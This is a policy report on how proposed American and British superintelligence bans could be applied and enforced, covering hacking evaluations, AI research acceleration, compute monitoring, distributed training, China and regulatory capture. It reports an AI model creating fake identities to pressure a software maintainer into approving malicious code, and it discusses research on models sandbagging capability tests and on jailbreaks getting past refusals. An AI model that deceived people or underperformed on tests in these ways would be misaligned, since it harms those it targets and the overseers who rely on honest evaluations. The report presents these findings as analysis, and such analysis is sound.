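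If the runs were independent and GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were p, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be p¹², which is below 5% for any p under 0.78. The model therefore very probably succeeds more than three-quarters of the time under these conditions.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to help with hacking, and no security staff were watching the network, although it had automated defences. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after first getting into the network. The result doesn't show that the model could get in from outside or evade an alert defender.

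This matters little for the American precursor trait of getting around restrictions to hack into computers, since a system can have that trait even if someone would catch it afterwards. But it is very important for the British definition of superintelligence, which concerns the ability to defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

The missing safeguards are a more awkward problem, because customers get a model that usually refuses. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, in which it tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one through, though OpenAI's monitoring might catch them first. The safeguards make the ability harder to reach but don't remove it from the model. OpenAI also holds the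 unguarded version, so the American ban on possession would apply to the company regardless of what its customers can do.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from challenges in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones, although the same model beat the British institute's hardest network in every completed run. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

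OpenAI gives its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical", to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Irregular's results are evidence against GPT-6.2 Astra having the first ability, while the institute's are evidence for the second. Either ability is enough, so OpenAI rates the model as Critical. A law that required both abilities might not cover it.

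### Automating AI research

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was an index combining many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

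That figure is rather sensitive to the choice of method and data. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

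The American bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" could refer to several different speeds. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that some staff say internal models speed them up about 12 times. The overall pace of progress has only about doubled.

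Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, showed how these numbers can fit together. Suppose better software and more training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, triple its old rate. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company runs no more experiments than before, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range at this step was four to nine times as much labour. She then raised the estimate to about ten, because the easy ideas are found first, and stressed that it was very uncertain.

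A prosecutor could therefore cite METR's work to argue that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers tenfold, while the defence could cite it to argue that AI speeds up progress by 40%. A doubling probably counts as "greatly" in ordinary English, but 40% might not.

The word "automate" is no easier to apply. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". This rules out full automation, but existing systems might still meet the British draft's definition, which requires only that AI do a substantial part of the research without a person approving each stage beforehand. Anthropic's figure of 26% of research done by AI with only high-level supervision could well be enough.

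In METR's time-horizon report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave publicly available models tasks that skilled people had also attempted, and rated each task by how long it took a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The best models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

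Models did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a serious gap for automating research, because choosing what to work on is largely a matter of judgement. But it is weak evidence against models greatly accelerating research, since people can choose the direction and leave the coding to AI.

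Neither report shows that a particular model has the trait described in the American bill. The Anthropic assessment measured a whole company, including its staff, chips and unreleased models, whereas the bill applies to individual systems. A prosecutor would still have to show how much of the acceleration came from the model in the case.

### Persuasion and deception

The trait in the American bill is deceiving humans, while the skill in the British bill is persuading people to do something that foreseeably causes serious harm. Evidence that a model is more persuasive than people would not be enough under either bill, because persuasion can be honest and harmless. Researchers also can't ethically run the most direct test of the British skill, which would have an AI try to talk real people into hurting themselves or others.

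An accident during a test by the AI Security Institute came closer. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The fake identities are good evidence for the American trait but weaker evidence for the British one, because a single attempt doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

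### Better than which people, and how often?

The sponsors' summary requires a system to match people, while the introduced bill requires it to beat them. Under either definition, whether a given model qualifies depends on the success rate required.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, make this easy to see. Its time horizon was 14 and a half hours at a 50% success rate, but only 63 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve in which the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is:

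P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and the two published figures imply that *s* is about 0.53. At a required success rate of 95%, the same curve gives a time horizon of about three minutes. That figure is an extrapolation and may be some way off, but a higher required success rate certainly shortens the time horizon. Depending on the rate it required, one court could credit the model with nearly two days of skilled work and another with about three minutes. People fail at long tasks too, so a fair comparison would also need their success rate.

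It matters just as much which people the models are compared with. METR's staff, who rejected the AI-designed tests, design such tests professionally. Most adults couldn't have produced a useful test either, so if the bill means the average adult, the models' failure to do so hardly counts against them. If it means the best specialist in each field, current models still fall short in many fields.

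Someone then has to choose and count the tasks. A list that divides programming into 40 tasks and treats teaching as one would favour AI more than a list based on how people spend their working days. Today's best models probably already outperform an average adult on written tasks in most domains, but they probably don't outperform specialists in most domains when the work depends on judgement. Either standard fits the published accounts of the bill.

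### Why a failed test proves little

The AI Security Institute described its hacking results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the network with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts. Simple capability tests in general can miss abilities that show up when testers let a model make many attempts, give it better tools, show it worked examples or train it a little more. Testers call these methods elicitation.

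Repeated attempts alone can change a test's result. A model that succeeds at an attack 5% of the time looks harmless in a test with three tries. With 50 independent tries, it has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker may need only one success. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques for improving models after training. Most of them raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

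Developers now usually want high scores, because high scores sell models. Under a capability ban, a high score could be evidence of a crime, so a developer would have good reason to test half-heartedly and could even make the model perform badly on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that simple instructions could make leading models do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) reported a more encouraging result. When models had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, retraining them on a few good examples was often enough to recover it. But this requires testers to be able to retrain the model, and few outsiders can.

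### What outsiders can't see

Because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, tests of public models can understate how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's internal models.

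Outsiders sometimes get early access. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and Anthropic gave METR a great deal of internal data. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, especially for anyone who fears a race, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement.

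Anthropic's own reports are a less reliable substitute. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's case inadequate because the survey was too small and a missing answer had been counted as a "no".

In August there was disagreement over whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its safety policy, defined as AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report called it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"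 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either figure, but under a law with the same threshold it could determine whether a company was committing a crime.

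### GPT-6.2 Astra under five rules

A compute limit is the simplest rule to apply, although OpenAI doesn't normally publish how much compute it uses to train its leading models. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example pass 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and OpenAI has far more chips than that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law also adds any later training to the original total, so a developer can't reset the count by releasing an updated version.

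| Rule | GPT-6.2 Astra | Why |
|---|---|---|
| American definition of superintelligence | Undecidable | The answer depends on the people, tasks and success rate chosen; no public test suggests that it could destroy or disempower humanity |
| American precursor list | Covered | It can hack into computers, and one trait is enough |
| British definition of superintelligence | Undecidable, though probably not covered | Nobody has published a test against defended government, police or military networks |
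| British list of precursor skills | Covered, once the Home Secretary makes the regulations | It hacked a network independently, with no human help |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Almost certainly covered | Its developer has ample chips, and older frontier models have already passed the limit, but OpenAI would have to confirm the figure |

Published accounts of the American bill give no minimum level for its hacking trait, so the trait probably covers weaker models too. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against Zero Energy but still solved 17% of Irregular's hard challenges. The bill could also cover any competent coding model from a firm competing with the established ones.

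The British draft can make it an offence to materially improve a precursor skill, but not merely to have one. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the network, to GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every completed run, was plainly material. The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify because both had perfect records, so Zero Energy can't show whether the newer model is more capable. The newer model did the job for 61% less, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a cheaper attack is a "meaningful increase" in capacity.

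### Could a court decide?

Gary Marcus has criticised the American bill as naive about benchmarking, and the record of AI tests gives his criticism some support. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and expected it to stay difficult for a while, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If Parliament or Congress wrote a specific benchmark into law, it would probably be out of date before the first case came to trial.

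A law can rely on expert judgement instead. ControlAI's draft does this in its rules on precautions, which let people with relevant expertise judge whether an improvement is material. Criminal law already uses similar standards for very serious offences. In Britain, causing death by dangerous driving can carry a life sentence, and the jury must decide whether the driving fell far below what it would expect of a competent and careful driver.

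This answers Marcus only in part. Jurors know what careful driving looks like, but they would depend entirely on experts to understand an AI evaluation. Experts would mostly agree that GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability to hack. But honest experts could give any figure between 1.1 and 2.9 for the acceleration of research, and some of the best evidence would be secret. American judges must also check that expert evidence is reliable. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they have considered whether others can test a method and whether it has a known error rate, and a redacted assessment would do badly on both.

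There are few qualified experts, and the companies want to hire them. Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, but a defence lawyer would still bring up the offer.

The burden of proof may matter more than any of this. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability. That is a sensible basis for precautions, but a prosecutor has to prove the ability beyond reasonable doubt. Officials often need much less. Under the British draft, a reasonable belief is enough for an emergency direction. The AI Security Institute's report would probably support a direction restricting Astra, even though it wouldn't prove that the model is a superintelligence.

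## Whether violations could be detected and stopped

A court can only rule on a model that the authorities know about. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need tens of thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, so a government could probably stop an established company from carrying one out within its borders. Smaller runs are easier to hide, and nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

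### A few owners and a few very large sites

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. A regulator with access to these suppliers' records could track most of the computing that the two developers do. It could stop either developer by ordering the suppliers to switch off the chips it uses.

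Much of this hardware is at a few very large sites. In November 2026 the largest by power was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, whose computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, at 946 megawatts. Both figures exceed the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts.

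China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2's. That is still more than enough to break most of the proposed limits. At the chip speed used earlier, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

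A regulator would have to watch more than the leading developers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. Some of those users could train a large model.

### How a regulator could find a training run

A company secretly attempting a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a country that forbids it would need about 100,000 chips for a month.

A violation could first be detected when the chips are bought. An order of 100,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, and only a few firms design such chips. Epoch AI already estimates who owns the world's AI chips from sellers' revenue, buyers' disclosures and press reports, and a government could demand the invoices. But invoices identify the buyer without showing where the chips are installed, and they don't help with smuggled chips. A compulsory registry would record every transfer, and timing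 a chip's response to a signal from a known location could confirm roughly where it is. Both are still proposals, and many of the chips now in use could never support the location check.

The chips also need a building with power and cooling, and outsiders can learn a lot about one. To study Horinger, Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and looked at the type, size and number of cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough figure for the power. Coloured ghosts in the images showed that the fans were turning, and chip sales data suggested which Huawei chips were available when each building opened. The estimate ranges widely, from the equivalent of 36,000 H100s to 141,000, but a regulator doesn't need a precise number to know where to send inspectors. There was also plenty of warning. Land clearing began in October 2023,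 and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

Satellite images are less useful for small sites. In September, Epoch AI's map of data centres covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute (*AI data centers*), and sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. Yet a 20-megawatt site could break the American pause within weeks. A regulator could ask domestic electricity companies to name their largest customers, but it can't do the same with foreign companies.

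If the company rents its chips, the supplier's bills are better evidence than a photograph. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long; 10,000 chips rented for a month can perform about 10²⁵ operations. They don't show whether the customer trained a model or ran one for the public. The British draft would make designated suppliers keep such records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers. A company could also split a run among several suppliers so that no part of it looks large, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to money launderers breaking up bank deposits. To detect this, somebody would have to combine the suppliers' records.

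Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. Arms control treaties have long used surprise inspections. Under the New START treaty, the US and Russia could each make up to 18 a year at the other's nuclear sites, until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Those inspectors could count missiles, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a forbidden model or recommending videos.

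*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at RAND, describes three technical ways to check for violations. Chips could keep a secure log of their work, or devices on the cables between chips could record the data that passes. Alternatively, a company could declare what it ran, and trusted computers could repeat parts of the work while power meters confirmed that nothing else was running. Some chips already have basic versions of the security features that logging would need. All three methods have unsolved problems, though, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that violators could get round them until researchers make substantial progress.

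Methods that rely on people are much closer to ready. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Extending these rewards to reports of illegal training runs would probably be the cheapest way to enforce a domestic ban. Frontier models take large teams to build, and some employees of the leading companies already support a ban.

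### Training spread over many small sites

A company can train a model on chips spread across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends a compressed record of the changes so that the copies can be averaged. Home broadband is fast enough to send these records.

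Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested the method against the strictest proposal available, the draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman also works. Rahman's simulation kept every site within the treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters and looked for the cheapest set that could reach each compute limit in about two years:

| Limit on training operations | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training run that gives an equally good model |
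|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (American pause) | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (California's law and S. 2938) | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Two sites with 16 chips each would be extremely hard to find, so the treaty's limit would be very hard to enforce. Hidden sites are less of a threat to a ban on superintelligence. Copies of the model diverge as they train separately, and each site can hold only a fairly small model, so the largest run in the table would produce a model no better than an ordinary run using a fifth of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than 20 times as much as that ordinary run. A developer is unlikely to overtake the frontier using 4,706 hidden sites, and buying 75,000 chips and hiring people to maintain them would leave a lot of evidence.

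The larger figures are also extrapolations. The biggest published run of this kind that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the American threshold. However, the British draft doesn't require owners to register clusters, and the accounts of the American bill mention no such rule, so an evader in either country could use fewer, larger sites than the simulation allowed.

Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections, and a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. The memory limit would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10²⁵ operations by roughly half. Monitoring internet traffic would be almost useless, because each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, well below the average American home's download speed.

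A training run spread across many sites is also harder to stop than one in a single data centre. Newer versions of the method let training continue when some sites drop out, so inspectors would have to raid many sites at once.

### Secret work by companies and governments

Training records reveal little about improvements that come later, when a company gives a finished model better tools or lets it spend longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many deployments, each too small to detect, may together use as much computing power as one large one. Automated AI research may be the hardest activity to spot from outside, because a model that helps design its successor uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers' questions. Power meters can't show whether a person approved each stage, as the British draft requires, so investigators would need the company's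 internal records or information from a member of staff.

A firm that owns its chips is harder to watch than one that rents them, because no outside supplier keeps a record of their use. Google therefore has more privacy than Anthropic, which rents chips from Google. Baker and colleagues say the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a company hiding a violation would keep the project to a small, loyal team.

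Governments can do more than private groups to hide a project. They can classify it, imprison anyone who talks about it and refuse entry to inspectors. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but gives them a low rating against states. Foreign intelligence agencies would therefore have to do much of the detection, and it is hard for them to prove a violation to other countries without exposing their sources. Finding a large state project would be easier than establishing what it was for. Outsiders know where Horinger is and roughly how powerful it is, but they can't see from satellite images which models are being trained there.

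### Models that companies have already downloaded

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American companies use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track, because people can rename a model and build it into another product. The chairmen openly oppose Beijing, so their account of China's motives calls for some caution, but the details about American companies come largely from the companies themselves.

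Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day there with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so tracing payments to the developers would not have revealed that the companies were using the models.

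Dangerous models spread the same way as harmless ones used for customer service. The House Homeland Security Committee's report cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, can build complete cyber exploits by itself. It was comparable in this ability to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Removing the Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

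The American bill's ban on possession would probably cover such a model, and the government could enforce it against companies, given time. DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, so a ban that took effect at once would put some firms in breach before they could comply. The chairmen also recommend an "AI bill of materials", according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). If this listed the models inside each product, it would make law-abiding firms much easier to inspect.

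It wouldn't help with criminals or hobbyists. Enforcing the law against individuals would be like policing film piracy, where authorities can punish a few people but copies remain available. The British draft doesn't ban possession. It could still punish someone for retraining a downloaded model to hack, but such retraining can take so few chips that no supplier would notice.

### Who gains when enforcement is uneven

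A ban would mostly burden the companies that are easiest to find, which have offices, audited accounts, large chip contracts and, in many cases, published reports on the dangers of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to obey it almost completely, while a small group with a few dozen chips could ignore it.

Even so, secrecy would limit what a domestic developer could gain from an illegal model. The developer couldn't advertise the model or sign a contract with a bank, and any employee could report the company for a reward. Secrecy is more useful to criminals and governments, which want to use a model rather than sell it.

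A foreign developer doesn't need to hide. If the law stopped OpenAI from training a better model while a Chinese company released one for free, OpenAI's customers abroad could switch to the Chinese model. Under the American bill, customers in the US couldn't switch if the model had a precursor trait. That would protect American developers from the competitor at home, but their US customers would have neither the Chinese model nor the better one OpenAI was stopped from training.

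### Would a national ban hand the lead to China?

Chinese developers are close enough behind to make this a reasonable fear. Their models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited to Congress in April. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models from any country were about four months behind the best closed ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, put China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, and ahead in energy. If American companies stopped training tomorrow and Chinese companies kept up their pace, China would probably catch up within a year.

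Pulling ahead would be harder, because China is short of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei is on course to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-speed memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The House committees themselves found that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the capabilities of American models. If so, an American halt would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have nothing newer to copy.

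But Chinese companies can also rent foreign cloud capacity equal to about a million H100s this year, and to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a *South China Morning Post* report. A million H100s is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. An American ban on training would leave many chips idle, and if their owners could rent them to Chinese developers, the ban would directly help China. The export controls proposed in the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill would have to cover remote access too, because a customer can use a chip in another country without anyone exporting it.

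Supporters of a ban can also argue that Beijing wants control over AI as well as progress. In July President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance the two. In October China proposed export controls on AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models if it chose. This is decent evidence that China might accept some limits on who gets its models, but it only weakly suggests that China would stop building better ones because the US had.

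A treaty would deal with the problem more directly, but governments might not sign one until they can check that others are complying. The best technical checks aren't ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the US might not need international cooperation if it keeps its lead through chip controls and very strong security. That option wouldn't help supporters of a ban much, because a country that stops its own developers can't keep a lead in models for long.

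The effects of a ban therefore depend heavily on how long it lasts. If the US paused for a year, with strict controls on chips and cloud access, it would probably lose most of its lead in models but still have far more hardware than China for catching up. A permanent ban would give China as long as it needed to build its own chips, so supporters of a permanent national ban will eventually need a treaty unless they think China couldn't build a superintelligence.

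## How a ban could help or hurt established firms in theory

A national ban could shift business between law-abiding domestic companies, as well as to foreign developers. Which companies gain depends on details such as whether the ban covers models already on sale. Critics of AI regulation often suspect that big firms want it because it keeps small ones out. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to control. The economic theory behind the accusation, which is more than 50 years old, supports the suspicion for some kinds of ban but suggests the opposite for others.

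### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually get regulation because they want it, and that it mainly serves their interests. Economists now closely associate the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

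According to Stigler, industries want four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitutes, and help with fixing prices. Control over entry is often worth more than cash. For example, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners would have had to share that money with every new refiner it attracted.

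The theory assumes that companies and politicians rationally pursue their own interests. Parties need votes and money, which an industry can supply, while most voters don't study a policy that costs each of them little. The assumption about voters fits the details of a superintelligence ban better than the ban itself. Millions of people may have an opinion on whether to forbid superintelligence, but very few will follow an argument about the meaning of "material improvement".

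Stigler also expected politics to limit what the largest firms could gain. Small firms have more influence over a political decision than over a market. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedures also cause expensive delays, and powerful outsiders get a say in how the industry runs. With AI, those outsiders would include campaigners and security agencies.

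Some regulation hurts the industry it covers, and Stigler gave heavy taxes on whiskey as an example. He treated such cases as exceptions, which is one reason Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, says he overclaimed. A ban on an industry's next product looks more like the whiskey tax than the oil quotas. Leading AI developers also need legal protection less than firms in most industries do, because a newcomer already has to obtain tens of thousands of chips.

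The economist Sam Peltzman later distinguished between creating a regulation and running it, as Conversable Economist (2022) describes. ControlAI wrote the British bill, so the industry clearly didn't acquire it in Stigler's sense. But the officials running it would depend on the companies for much of the information they needed to write its rules on precautions. Frontier AI also has three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: innovation is fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

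### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how a rule can attract both moral and commercial supporters. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of alcohol. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, which also benefited the bootleggers.

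Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, assumed that regulators try to minimise the burden on themselves rather than on society. They want to avoid mistakes, difficult enforcement and angry legislators, so they prefer simple rules that treat everyone alike. He assumed that companies and workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The bootleggers are harder to identify. A bootlegger profits by selling a banned product that legal sellers can't, so the closest equivalent is a foreign or secret developer that keeps building. A leading American company that obeyed the ban would be more like the owner of a closed bar. It would gain only if it had something legal to sell instead, such as an older model that the ban exempted.

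The theory also does not address whether the Baptists are right. A rule can enrich a bootlegger and still prevent more harm than it causes. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler and Yandle explain why a company might support a rule, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when such a rule would be profitable for it. The model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small rivals, which accept it. The dominant firm can raise every firm's costs, for example by winning a mandatory product standard. The rivals then sell less at any given price, which lets the dominant firm charge more.

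The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the rule doesn't change what customers want, their model gives this condition:

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and η measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to the price.

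Suppose a testing rule adds $3 to small developers' cost of supplying a million tokens and $1 to the leader's. The leader has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1/(0.4 × 2) = 2.25, so the price rises by $3/2.25 = $1.33 and the leader gains 33 cents per million tokens. If customers are more willing to leave, so that ε is 3, the right-hand side is 4.75, the price rises by only 63 cents and the leader loses 37 cents per million tokens.

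If a ban still allows free open-weight models, AI companies' customers may well be willing to switch to them, and the leading company would then find it hard to raise its price. The AI market also has more than one leading firm, and none of them can write a law alone, so Salop and Scheffman's assumptions fit it only roughly.

### Three companies under five rules

Three hypothetical developers have models scored on a general capability index. The leader scores 100 and has annual revenue of $60 billion, the follower scores 92 and has $800 million, and the newcomer scores 76 and has $20 million.

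The revenues are fairly realistic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts annualised revenue in August 2026 at about $65 billion for Anthropic, more than $40 billion for OpenAI and below $1 billion for every other dedicated model developer. The eight-point gap is the average Epoch AI measured between the best open-weight and closed models. That gap represents four months, so progress is about two points a month and the newcomer is a year behind the leader.

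Suppose all three companies improve at that rate unless a rule stops them. The table shows their scores after two years.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Newcomer | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 148 | 140 | 124 | Nobody |
| Cap above everyone, at 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | Follower and newcomer |
| Cap below the leader, at 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | Follower and newcomer, sooner |
| No company may improve on its own best model | 100 | 92 | 76 | Nobody, but the leader's position is secure |
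| Licence costing $50 million a year | 148 | 140 | Leaves the market | Leader and follower |
| Cap at 80 that exempts existing models | 100 | 92 | 80 | Leader and follower, protected from new rivals |

A cap of 120, above every firm's current level, changes little at first. The leader reaches it after 10 months, the follower after 14 and the newcomer after 22. From month 14, the follower's product is as good as the leader's. With a cap of 96, the leader has to withdraw its best model on the first day, and the follower catches up two months later.

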